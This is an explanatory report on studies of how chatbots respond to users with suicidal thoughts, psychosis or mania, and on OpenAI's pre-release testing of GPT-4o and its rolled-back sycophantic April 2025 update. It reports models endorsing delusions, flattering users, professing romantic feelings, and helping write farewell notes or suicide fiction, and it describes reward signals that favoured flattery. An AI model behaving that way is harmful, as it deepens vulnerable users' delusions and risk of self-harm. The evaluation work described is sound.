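Transluce ran more than 50,000 conversations, averaging about 20 messages each, between 157 simulated users and 77 model variants from eight developers. The simulated users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and many were designed to be difficult. Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, which the team defined with more than 30 clinical experts from organisations such as the American Psychological Association and Crisis Text Line.

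Half of those behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The other half are exploratory ones that the team identified during the evaluation. A bad score on the first half is therefore stronger evidence of danger than a bad score on the second.

The newest models did much better than those of 2024 and 2025. They almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they steered users toward human support more often. They reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5.

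The improvement is more trustworthy than the percentages because old and new models were tested with the same simulated users. If those users are unrealistic or the judges too lenient, the results for both generations are affected. As with SIM-VAIL, the percentages don't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong. The worst of the newest models reinforced delusions or mania at a rate of 36%, about 18 times the rate of the best, so a user's risk still depends a great deal on which chatbot they use.

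### Farewell notes and fiction

Many of the remaining failures occur when a chatbot treats the user's situation as a practical task. If a user mentions that he has given away his dog and then asks for a short story about a man of his age, in his town, who decides to die, recent models will often write it. They also sometimes help with farewell notes to relatives. "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task," Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, says in Axios' *Study*. During the research, a friend of Schwettmann's shared fiction that Claude had been writing about the friend's own suicide, including Claude's prediction of how Schwettmann might react.

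Refusing every request for a story about suicide would be a poor solution, because novelists and bereaved people write such stories. Transluce calls such writing a gray area, and nobody knows how often it pushes someone closer to an attempt or gives them a way to express despair. Helping with a farewell note is harder to defend, because the person asking may be preparing to die.

Axios also reports that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same reply. A chatbot may urge the user to seek support and then supply the note. This is some improvement, since older systems were more likely to supply it without that advice. But a test that only checks whether the reply mentions a crisis line would pass such a reply, so evaluators need to score the advice and the material separately.

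### Does the app behave like the API?

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* that researchers almost never test chatbot apps directly. Connecting a simulated user to an API takes a few lines of code, while testing an app can mean typing messages by hand. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to study how their apps differ from their APIs.

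Transluce found that the apps were generally no safer than the APIs despite their extra safeguards, except that the apps showed banners with crisis resources. A Canadian audit by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), which tested for the harms listed in a proposed law, found ChatGPT's app safer than its API. Whether an app is safer may depend on the product and the harm, so it is too early to generalize.

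The Transluce result suggests that evaluators who can only use the API can still get a reasonable idea of how current models reply to people in crisis in these three companies' apps. It also weakens a common defence, that a bad API result is unfair because the app would have caught the problem. An evaluator could check whether the app does so, with little effort, by repeating a few dozen of the worst conversations there.

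Tests through the API still can't cover banners, alerts to parents or estimates of the user's age, because the API has none of them. GPT-4o and its contemporaries are now available only through the API, so nobody can measure what their users would have seen at the time. The 69% to 82% figures describe those models without whatever safeguards, instructions or memory those users had.

### Replaying real conversations

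Moore had become convinced that simulations weren't enough to understand how chatbots affect mental health, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health*. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) therefore built a test from 589 conversation histories in the chat logs that Moore's team had analysed earlier. The histories came from 18 of the 19 people, and most of the original chatbot replies came from GPT-4o.

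The histories are excerpts of up to 20 messages. To test GPT-5.4 on the fifth user message in an excerpt, the researchers give it the four original exchanges before that message, including the original chatbot's replies, and then the message itself. GPT-5.4 writes an answer, a judge scores it, and the researchers discard it. For the sixth message, the model again gets the original history, without its own earlier answer. Every model therefore faces the same situations.

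The judge, GPT-5.1, looked for 16 behaviours in five groups. A model's score for each behaviour is the share of its replies that show it. The table covers the four groups of undesirable behaviour.

| Behaviour | Original replies | GPT-4o, run again | GPT-5.4 | Range across all models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional, such as endorsing a false belief | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% | 11.2% to 70.0% |
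| Sycophantic, such as calling the user's ideas momentous | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% | 9.9% to 37.6% |
| Relational, such as professing romantic feelings | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% | 7.1% to 53.4% |
| Facilitating self-harm or violence | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% | 0.0% to 11.6% |

The fifth group is desirable: discouraging self-harm or violence. GPT-5.4 did this in 63.2% of replies, compared with 25.0% of the original ones.

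OpenAI's models got worse before they improved. Delusional replies rose from 32.3% with GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell with GPT-5.4. Sycophancy also rose, but then fell only to about GPT-4 Turbo's level, so it is the clearest case of a behaviour that newer models haven't reduced over the whole period. Developers can't assume that a newer model is safer, so they have to test each one.

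Larger models didn't reliably do better either. Anthropic's large Opus 4.7 showed relational behaviour in 27.0% of replies and its smaller Haiku 4.5 in 13.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave more delusional replies than the smaller Flash-Lite version (64.1% against 56.0%). Letting GPT-5.4 reason for longer before answering lowered its delusional replies by 2.6 percentage points, which could be chance. The Qwen models show their reasoning, and the researchers found that the largest one's reasoning often justified a harmful reply as creative writing, metaphor or roleplay. One justification was that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense but was alive within the story through the user's love. This resembles the failure Transluce found, in which a creative task makes a model less careful.

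The groups should be read together because a model can do well on one and poorly on another. The smallest Qwen model had the lowest sycophancy of any model (9.9%) and gave few delusional replies, but it discouraged harm in only 5.0% of cases.

### What long histories do

The researchers also added 350 earlier messages to the conversation histories. After a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots then failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. With more history, GPT-5.4 also gave more delusional replies and discouraged violence less.

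Longer conversations seem to weaken some safeguards, and not only because they contain more bad replies for the chatbot to copy. Moore and colleagues fitted a model that accounted for how often the behaviour had already appeared in the history. Each additional 100 messages still raised delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and relational ones by about 6, and lowered discouragement of harm by about 4. Length had no clear effect on sycophancy or on facilitating harm. A test with 20 messages will therefore probably make a chatbot look safer than it is in the conversations that worry clinicians most.

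### Real histories and simulated ones

A real chat history contains things that a language model would be unlikely to invent, such as private jokes, half-finished theories and details of one person's life gathered over weeks. It also lets an evaluator test whether a chatbot can recover when it enters a conversation that has already gone wrong. A simulated user may not be able to produce such a conversation from scratch in ten turns. Companies face this situation whenever they replace the model behind an app, because some users continue old conversations.

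The drawback is that the user in the log can't respond to the chatbot being tested. If GPT-5.4 gently questions a delusion in its fifth reply, the user's next message is still the one they wrote after GPT-4o had agreed. DelusionEval therefore can't show whether questioning the delusion would have calmed the user or driven them away. A simulated user does respond to what the chatbot writes, though the response may be unrealistic.

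Real histories also reflect the chatbot that produced them. The researchers picked excerpts in which the original replies showed the behaviours they wanted to test, so the set covers GPT-4o's faults well but would miss a fault that no earlier model had. This selection also makes it harder to interpret the most surprising result in the table, that GPT-4o did much better when the researchers reran it than in the original logs. If a model endorses a delusion half the time and a researcher selects the cases where it did, a second attempt will look better even if the model has not changed. Moore and colleagues expected this, and add that the original users may have had a different version, other instructions or remembered conversations, none of which the replay includes. If so, DelusionEval underestimates how badly some real chatbots behave.

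The study drew on only 18 people, who each contributed between 3 and 99 excerpts, but leaving out one person at a time didn't reverse any of the main comparisons. The judge matched human labels only 77.9% of the time, so differences of a few points between models mean little. The researchers also replaced real names with invented full names, sometimes with professional titles, which may have allowed some models to detect the test.

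### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, promising to alert parents to dangerous chats and make the chatbot behave less like a "friend". The product is a set of instructions, classifiers and settings that OpenAI turns on in ChatGPT for accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. It has no separate app or model, so evaluators can test it only through the ChatGPT app.

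Common Sense Media's research arm tested ChatGPT with teen accounts in July and early August, then ran the same prompts again on the same kinds of accounts after the launch. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published on 7 October, covers more than 4,000 prompts and rates ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18, the worst of five levels. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT* (2025) had rated it a high risk, one level lower, the previous October.

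Some protections held. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay. Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which draws on a TechCrunch story, reports that the teen version had also largely stopped asking follow-up questions that prolong conversations, but that it still used other language that invited people to keep chatting, even in a crisis.

Other protections failed. After the launch, ChatGPT didn't make more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that testers thought it should have made. It also scored below the institute's 95% threshold on three of the five severe harms that the institute treats as red lines. Some results were worse than before the launch. Test accounts registered as adults never switched to the teen version over many days, even after a tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is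 an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said that the new version didn't behave very differently from the old one and that parents would have no way of knowing this.

The most worrying failure is in the parental alerts. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Alerts might still work on some new accounts, because if 13 independent accounts produce no alerts, the true rate could be as high as 21%, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. But a parent who has read OpenAI's announcement would expect a rate much closer to 100%.

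OpenAI may have a reason to wait for a pattern before alerting parents. Few teenagers are in danger in any given week, so even a fairly accurate detector could send more false alerts than correct ones. Parents might start to ignore the alerts, and some teenagers who were not in danger would lose their privacy. The Youth AI Safety Institute explains in its methodology that it deliberately favours catching cases over avoiding false alarms because a miss can be fatal. Both concerns are legitimate, but waiting for a pattern is hardest to justify when a teenager explicitly states suicidal intent.

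Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and said the testing did not reflect how its teen safeguards work. The objection is partly valid if the safeguards rely on months of ordinary use, which a new test account doesn't have. But real teenagers also open new accounts, and some will mention suicide in the first week. OpenAI could settle much of this dispute by publishing how often alerts reach parents after a clear disclosure, grouped by how long the account has existed.

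OpenAI changes ChatGPT often, so a difference between the July and September results might come from an update other than the teen features. That makes it hard to blame those features for the results that got worse. This problem matters less to parents, who want to know how the product behaves now.

### How independent are the evaluators?

Each of the three depends on AI companies in some way, for data or money.

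Transluce made its simulated users more realistic with data from OpenAI and Anthropic, which scanned their users' chats over a set period and shared anonymised patterns rather than the conversations themselves. This addresses one of the main objections to simulation, but outsiders can't check whether the patterns fairly represent the chats. The other six developers supplied no such data, so the simulated users are modelled on people who talk to ChatGPT and Claude. A company that dislikes its results could also refuse to share data next time, which could put pressure on an evaluator that has come to rely on it.

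The usual remedy is openness, and the evaluation does well on this. Transluce published a template of the legal agreements it signed with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a disclosure of its working conditions that follows an AI Evaluator Forum standard. It also released the transcripts, personas and rubrics. Another team can check the ranking by giving the same 50,000 transcripts to a different judge, which is a stronger safeguard than any statement about independence.

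OpenAI and Google helped to fund DelusionEval. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was still the most sycophantic model in the test. OpenAI's newest models did very well, but the judge was also an OpenAI model. SIM-VAIL found that judge models score their own replies more leniently, and they may also favour closely related models. Rerunning the test with a judge from another company would show whether this affected the results.

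The Youth AI Safety Institute takes money from industry, including makers of some of the products it rates, and says it keeps full control over what it publishes. Its verdict on ChatGPT suggests it is willing to offend a large company. The institute may also have reasons to be strict, because Common Sense Media, which *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) describes as an advocacy group, campaigns on the issues the institute tests. Publishing all the prompts and replies would let readers judge for themselves, but would also let OpenAI train on them.

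### Where the results agree

The most blatant failures have become rare in the leading products. The newest models Transluce tested almost never encouraged suicide, GPT-5.4 facilitated harm in under 1% of replies to real chat histories, and ChatGPT for Teens refused explicit sexual roleplay. One exception is a version of Grok 4.20 that facilitated harm in 11.6% of replies, about as often as the chatbots that wrote the original replies in those histories.

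Chatbots are worse at actively protecting people. GPT-5.4 failed to discourage harm in more than a third of the relevant replies, and ChatGPT missed over a quarter of crisis referrals for teenagers. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports similar results from other research: chatbots spotted distress well but often failed to refer users to help.

Transluce found that newer models connect people to human support much more often. Its apparent disagreement with Common Sense Media comes mostly from their different standards. Transluce compared new models with old ones, whereas Common Sense Media compared ChatGPT with a fixed threshold. A chatbot that went from making 40% of warranted referrals to making 74% would show great improvement by the first standard but clearly fail the second. The tests also cover different people, since Common Sense Media's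 testers posed as teenagers and their testing included disordered eating.

The percentages for delusions differ for other reasons.

| | Transluce | Moore and colleagues | Youth AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Models through the API, and three companies' apps | Models through the API | ChatGPT's app, with teen accounts |
| User | Simulated, and responds to the chatbot | Real, but the messages are fixed | Testers posing as teenagers |
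| Starting point | A new conversation | The middle of a harmful one | New accounts and accounts with weeks of history |
| Main comparison | Newer and older models | Different models on the same histories | Before and after a launch |

Transluce reports the share of conversations in which a model reinforced a delusion, while DelusionEval reports the share of replies. If each reply independently had a 10% chance of endorsing a delusion, 65% of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one endorsement (1 − 0.9^10). Real endorsements cluster, so the gap would be smaller, but counting by conversation still gives higher figures. However, DelusionEval starts in the middle of a delusional conversation, which raises its figures. A company can therefore usually choose the lower of two figures to quote, and comparisons between models are reliable only within the same test.

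### Running such tests before release

All these results describe products that people were already using. The Common Sense Media assessment appeared seven weeks after ChatGPT for Teens launched, and its tests, run in July, could examine only the product that ChatGPT for Teens replaced. The methods don't require this delay. Transluce averaged about 650 conversations per model variant, which a computer can run quickly, and Transluce plans to release its tools by the end of 2026.

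Outside evaluators lack access to the finished product before release. They would need the version users will get, including its memory, banners and classifiers. For ChatGPT for Teens, access to the underlying model would have been almost useless. OpenAI could have supplied test accounts filled with weeks of invented conversations, so that evaluators could check the alerts on old and new accounts without waiting for histories to build up. The before-and-after design would also work better before release, because evaluators could test the current and planned versions in the same week.

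Before the test starts, the company and the evaluator would also need to agree on terms that still hold if the result is bad: the threshold, who can see a failure, and whether the evaluator can publish if the company releases the chatbot anyway. Some personas and histories would have to stay secret, unlike Transluce's, so that companies can't tune their models to them.

Moore and colleagues limited their main test to 20 messages, partly because they couldn't reliably remove identifying details from longer histories of real conversations, but the longer histories revealed the most serious weaknesses. A developer could replay such conversations on its own servers, using logs from consenting users, and let outside researchers choose the cases and check the scoring. The logs would still come from people using an older version. If the planned update introduces a kind of memory or voice that nobody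 has used before, evaluators would have to rely on simulation and small trials.

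## What did OpenAI check before it released GPT-4o and its April 2025 update?

Transluce and Moore's team both found GPT-4o far more likely than the newest OpenAI models to go along with delusions, but they tested it long after its release. OpenAI could have looked for the same fault beforehand. Its publications and the accounts of its staff describe in fair detail what it checked before launching GPT-4o in May 2024 and before updating it in April 2025.

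### Warnings between 2020 and 2023

Some OpenAI employees worried about emotionally vulnerable users before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 other companies could build products on OpenAI's language model through its API. One such product was Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends. Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their companions. Steven Adler, who worked on safety and policy research at OpenAI, said that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety or suicidal tendencies.

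In Gretchen Krueger's tests that year, the model sometimes gave detailed guidance on eating disorders and suicide. This was a different hazard, because people were confiding in a model that nobody had trained to support them. OpenAI employees argued in memos and on Slack about whether Replika should keep its access to OpenAI's models. Krueger thought it was risky, while others thought adults should be free to use such an app. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for "adult content". That rule covered erotic chat but not dependence, since people can also become attached to a companion that never mentions sex. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

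Sycophancy was also a known risk before GPT-4o. A researcher described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic built a test for sycophancy in 2022. In 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine. In long conversations, the chatbot made threats and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. OpenAI staff then discussed how such models might manipulate people.

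By the time OpenAI was preparing GPT-4o, its staff had already discussed dependence, dangerous answers about suicide, and manipulation. Discussing these hazards protects people only if someone also tests for them and can delay a release based on the results.

### What OpenAI tested before GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 13 May 2024 but held back some of its voice and other multimedia features. It published its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August. A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests, and this one deals mainly with voice. For text and images, OpenAI wrote that it had found no risks beyond those in its reports on earlier models.

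More than 100 outside testers, known as red teamers, looked for faults in GPT-4o between early March and late June. Ten of them began by testing single exchanges with early versions. In each of the last two phases, 65 people held longer conversations, using the iPhone app in the final phase. The red teamers examined self-harm and the risk that people would treat the model as human, among many other topics, including copyright, fraud and privacy. OpenAI released the text version in the middle of this period, so part of the red teaming came too late to affect that launch. Two outside organisations, METR and Apollo Research, also assessed the model after the text launch, but they examined whether it could act autonomously or scheme against its overseers, not how it behaved towards users.

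The system card briefly discusses emotional reliance. During early testing, some people used language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases seemed benign but wanted to study how they developed over longer periods. It recognised that people might come to need less human company, which could help lonely users but damage healthy relationships. It also warned that a model that remembers details about its users could make them dependent. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that red teamers who tried the new voice thanked the chatbot more often and told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended.

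This passage described the hazard well, and OpenAI published it about a year before the wave of reported delusions. But OpenAI put it in a chapter on societal impacts, separate from the risks for which it described countermeasures and test results. OpenAI gave no measurement of emotional reliance and no level of reliance at which it would delay a release. It promised more research, which led to its study with MIT.

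The tests that produced numbers measured things other than psychological harm. On OpenAI's existing safety tests, 95% of GPT-4o's text replies were free of unsafe content. The model beat its predecessor on 21 of 22 tests of medical knowledge, such as licensing exam questions, but a model can answer exam questions about depression correctly and still mishandle a depressed user. OpenAI also rated GPT-4o's text as a medium risk for persuasion, because it was more persuasive than professional human writing in three of 12 comparisons. These comparisons are the closest the system card comes to measuring a psychological effect, but they concerned political opinions rather than how nightly conversations with a chatbot affect a user's beliefs.

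### Was the testing rushed?

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported (in a story republished by the Sun Journal) that OpenAI had hurried some of its tests of GPT-4o. The tests were part of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's procedure for catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Three anonymous sources said that some safety staff had felt pressure to speed through them to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. Despite employees' complaints, testers completed them in a single week. One source said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

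A member of the preparedness team, also anonymous, agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but said the week had been long enough to complete the tests. The team had rehearsed and had evaluators ready in several cities. It had also agreed with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version the team had already tested. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and would allow more time in future.

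Adam Raine's parents allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024 but moved the release up after its chief executive, Sam Altman, learned that Google would present its new Gemini model on 14 May. The Los Angeles Times (2025) quotes their claim that the new deadline "made proper safety testing impossible". The mother of Alice Carrier, who died by suicide at 24, makes similar allegations in *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed in 2026, and contrasts GPT-4o's week of safety testing with more than six months for GPT-4.

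| Claim about the launch | Status | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Testers did the final catastrophic-risk tests in one week | Confirmed by OpenAI's preparedness team | Washington Post |
| OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before those tests began | Reported from anonymous sources | Washington Post |
| OpenAI cut months of planned testing to one week | Alleged | Both lawsuits |
| Altman moved the launch forward to get ahead of Google | Alleged | Both lawsuits |
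| Altman overruled staff who wanted more time | Alleged | Both lawsuits |

The launch came one day before Google's event, which fits the allegation about the motive but doesn't prove it. The week that the Post's sources described was for testing catastrophic risks, and red teamers had been at work since March, but the lawsuits describe that week as if it had been all of GPT-4o's safety testing.

With another two months, OpenAI's preparedness team would have tested more thoroughly for weapons and hacking risks, but its framework didn't cover sycophancy or emotional reliance. The rush suggests that OpenAI let the launch date determine how long testing could take, but the lack of suitable tests probably better explains why it missed the psychological problems.

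*OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that OpenAI, in a court filing answering the Raines, said GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release. The main text of the system card lists self-harm among the red teamers' topics, but it doesn't describe a test of how the model treats someone who is suicidal, delusional or dependent on it. OpenAI may have run such tests without publishing them, and releasing the prompts, scores and dates would show whether it did.

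The Raines also allege that the hurry affected the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. They say it required ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm, but also to assume users had good intentions and not ask what they were. According to them, OpenAI's guidelines had required a refusal such as "I can't answer that" until May 2024.

The older rule may not have been safer, given Morrin's objections to flat refusals. But if OpenAI did discourage questions about intent, that was a serious mistake. Chatbots also often failed to ask about intent in the VERA-MH conversations.

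### Self-harm scores published a year later

The GPT-5 system card, which OpenAI published on 7 August 2025, included new results for GPT-4o. According to the Raines, GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests, but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The Raines conclude that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely with isolated prompts, which falsely made it look perfectly safe.

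The drop of 26.5 percentage points between the two scores reflects the difficulty of the tests as well as the length of the conversations. OpenAI described what appear to be the same two sets of tests in its safety report on ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks for users. The newer set has many more turns per conversation, but OpenAI also made it harder on purpose and expected lower scores. To separate the two effects, a tester could put the same request to the model at the start of a conversation and again after 20 turns.

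It's also unclear which version of GPT-4o the scores come from. In its later report on GPT-5.4, OpenAI wrote that it takes the scores of older models from their latest versions. If it did the same in August 2025, the 73.5% comes from a version that OpenAI had updated several times since May 2024, and it can't show what a multi-turn test would have found before the launch.

The Raines are partly right about the original tests. The later groups of red teamers held multi-turn conversations with GPT-4o, so OpenAI didn't rely only on single prompts. But red teamers explore a model and report what they find. A scored test can be repeated on every new version and its results compared with a threshold, and the main text of GPT-4o's 2024 system card gives no multi-turn self-harm score.

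The newer set contains conversations that OpenAI considers representative of real use. By May 2024 the company had about 18 months of ChatGPT conversations, so it could probably have built a similar set before it launched GPT-4o.

On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work better in short exchanges. It issued the statement after news reports about the case (Hendrix, 2025, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). According to the passage quoted in the complaint, ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that breaks its own rules. OpenAI wrote that it had learned this "over time". The Raines allege that OpenAI knew about the problem and concealed it, but that phrase doesn't show whether OpenAI knew in May 2024 or found out from users later.

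### How the April 2025 update passed review

In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for problems such as fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress, so the company had no good way to find out how many users were affected.

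OpenAI engineers made many versions of the next GPT-4o update and kept a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. A version that staff called HH did best when the company tested these candidates on some of its users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

On 2 May 2025, a week after releasing HH, OpenAI published a post-mortem that explained its review process. The table lists the main steps and their results.

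| Review step | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, run without live users | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Spot checks by in-house experts | How the model came across in conversation | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers about topics such as suicide and health | HH was among the candidates with the best scores, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
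| Small A/B tests, in which some users get the new version | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI reserved red teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product, and wrote system cards only for big launches. It expected the April update to be fairly subtle and didn't plan to announce it. Under these rules, OpenAI could change how ChatGPT talked to hundreds of millions of people without any outsider testing the update first.

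None of OpenAI's pre-release checks measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and its Model Spec explicitly discouraged the behaviour. Its researchers were also working on emotional reliance and mirroring, but none of that research had become part of the checks. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that work on a sycophancy test was already under way and that some AI experts were astounded OpenAI didn't have one yet.

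### How thumbs-up ratings weakened the check on flattery

HH combined several changes, including new ways of using memory, fresher data and users' feedback. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means that something went wrong, but people also give a thumbs-up to answers that flatter them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

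A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose that training scores each reply with two signals, where w is the weight of the primary one:

score = w × primary signal + (1 − w) × user rating

In an invented example, an honest reply to a bad business plan gets 0.8 from the primary signal and 0.5 from users, while a flattering reply gets 0.4 from the primary signal and 0.8 from users. OpenAI hasn't published its real signals or weights.

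| Weight of the primary signal (w) | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.680 | 0.560 |
| 0.45 | 0.635 | 0.620 |
| 0.40 | 0.620 | 0.640 |

When the weight falls from 0.60 to 0.45, the honest reply still scores higher than the flattering one, so the change looks harmless. A further, much smaller fall to 0.40 makes the flattering reply score higher, and training then pushes the model towards flattery. Several adjustments can therefore each pass their own test and still cause problems together, as OpenAI suspects happened in April.

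OpenAI also saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it does so in general.

OpenAI announced the rollback on 29 April in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement that preceded its full post-mortem. The copy of the statement on OpenAI's developer forum describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how the company trains its models, but the post-mortem presents them as an additional signal in this update. It is therefore unclear how much of the signal was new and how much OpenAI had only given more weight. The earlier statement also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, which can miss later harm because a user can rate one flattering answer highly and still be worse off after a month of them.

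The A/B test couldn't correct this mistake because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had trained HH to earn. A model that flatters people will do well in both the training and the test. An independent check would have needed a different measure, such as how often the model agrees with a false statement when the user sounds sure of it.

### Why OpenAI released it anyway

Only the in-house experts noticed anything wrong, and accounts differ on how clearly they identified it. According to OpenAI's post-mortem, testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy; some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and some felt the behaviour was slightly off. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three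 employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but nobody entered it in the formal review. If nobody had recognised the problem, OpenAI mainly needed better tests, but if a whole team had recognised it and the company released HH anyway, OpenAI also needed to change who could stop a launch.

OpenAI said it had to decide whether some testers' subjective impressions were reason enough to withhold an update with good test results. It launched the update because the users in the trial had responded well, and later admitted that "this was the wrong call".

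The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight, since companies can't cancel every update that an experienced tester dislikes. But OpenAI could have delayed the launch to test HH further. Testers could have written a hundred prompts in which a user proposes a bad idea or states a false belief, and compared HH's answers with those of the existing version. That would have taken days at most and shown whether the testers' unease reflected a real change.

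### The rollback, and what users got back

OpenAI began releasing HH on 24 April and finished the next day. Altman announced that the update had improved ChatGPT's "intelligence and personality". Users complained almost immediately. When one user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea had potential. Another pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about going hungry, and ChatGPT wrote some that celebrated hunger, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

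By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. It changed the system prompt that night and began the full rollback on Monday. HH had been available for about five days. The company caught the problem quickly because it affected ordinary conversations and the users who noticed it complained loudly. If the fault had appeared only with people who were becoming delusional, OpenAI would have received far fewer complaints, and the people affected might have been HH's most enthusiastic users.

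OpenAI returned to an earlier version from late March, known inside the company as GG, and told users that it was more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

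OpenAI was restoring a model, GG, that it had not tested for sycophancy before release, just as it had not tested HH. GG was probably less sycophantic than HH, but nobody outside the company can say by how much. Adam Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before HH came out, so that update can't have contributed to his death. An account of GPT-4o's risks that covers only the five days of HH would leave out most of the period in which people reported harm. OpenAI didn't replace GPT-4o as the default model until August, when it released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusions.

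### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI's main promise in the post-mortem was to stop a release if the model's behaviour failed its checks. It wrote that for every launch it would formally approve the model's behaviour, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality. It also committed to blocking a launch because of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. Under that rule, the objections to HH could have been enough to stop it.

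The company also promised to:

- add sycophancy tests to the release process
- give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and check more closely whether models follow the Model Spec
- sometimes let volunteers try a version before its release and give direct feedback
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

These were the right problems to address, and few companies have described a failed release in such detail. But OpenAI didn't state how sycophantic a model would have to be to fail, who would decide, or whether it would publish the results. Without a threshold set in advance, managers under pressure to launch can still decide that a tester's objection isn't serious enough. Volunteers for an early version may also be those who like ChatGPT most, so their feedback could repeat the bias of the A/B test.

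In its statement of 29 April, OpenAI said it would revise how it uses feedback and give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Weighting long-term satisfaction should help if OpenAI can measure it well, but someone who depends on a chatbot may report being very satisfied with it.

OpenAI made firmer promises about sycophancy than about emotional reliance, which it mentioned only as a subject of research that wasn't yet part of its release process. It later added simulated multi-turn tests of emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm before launching GPT-5.3 Instant.

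## What do companies test before release now?

In October 2025, six months after the April update, OpenAI announced that its standard safety tests for every future model would include emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide, such as psychosis and mania. Its standard tests in this area had previously covered only suicide and self-harm.

### How the October 2025 tests worked

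OpenAI began with guides, or "taxonomies," that describe sensitive conversations and good and bad ways to reply. Outside clinicians reviewed the definitions. OpenAI used the guides to train the model and to score it, and also to estimate how common such conversations are.

Each test is a set of difficult conversations. The model writes a reply, and a second model checks whether the reply breaks OpenAI's policies. The score, which OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) calls "not_unsafe", is the share of replies that don't break the policies. The table compares the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model with its replacement, released on 3 October.

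| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
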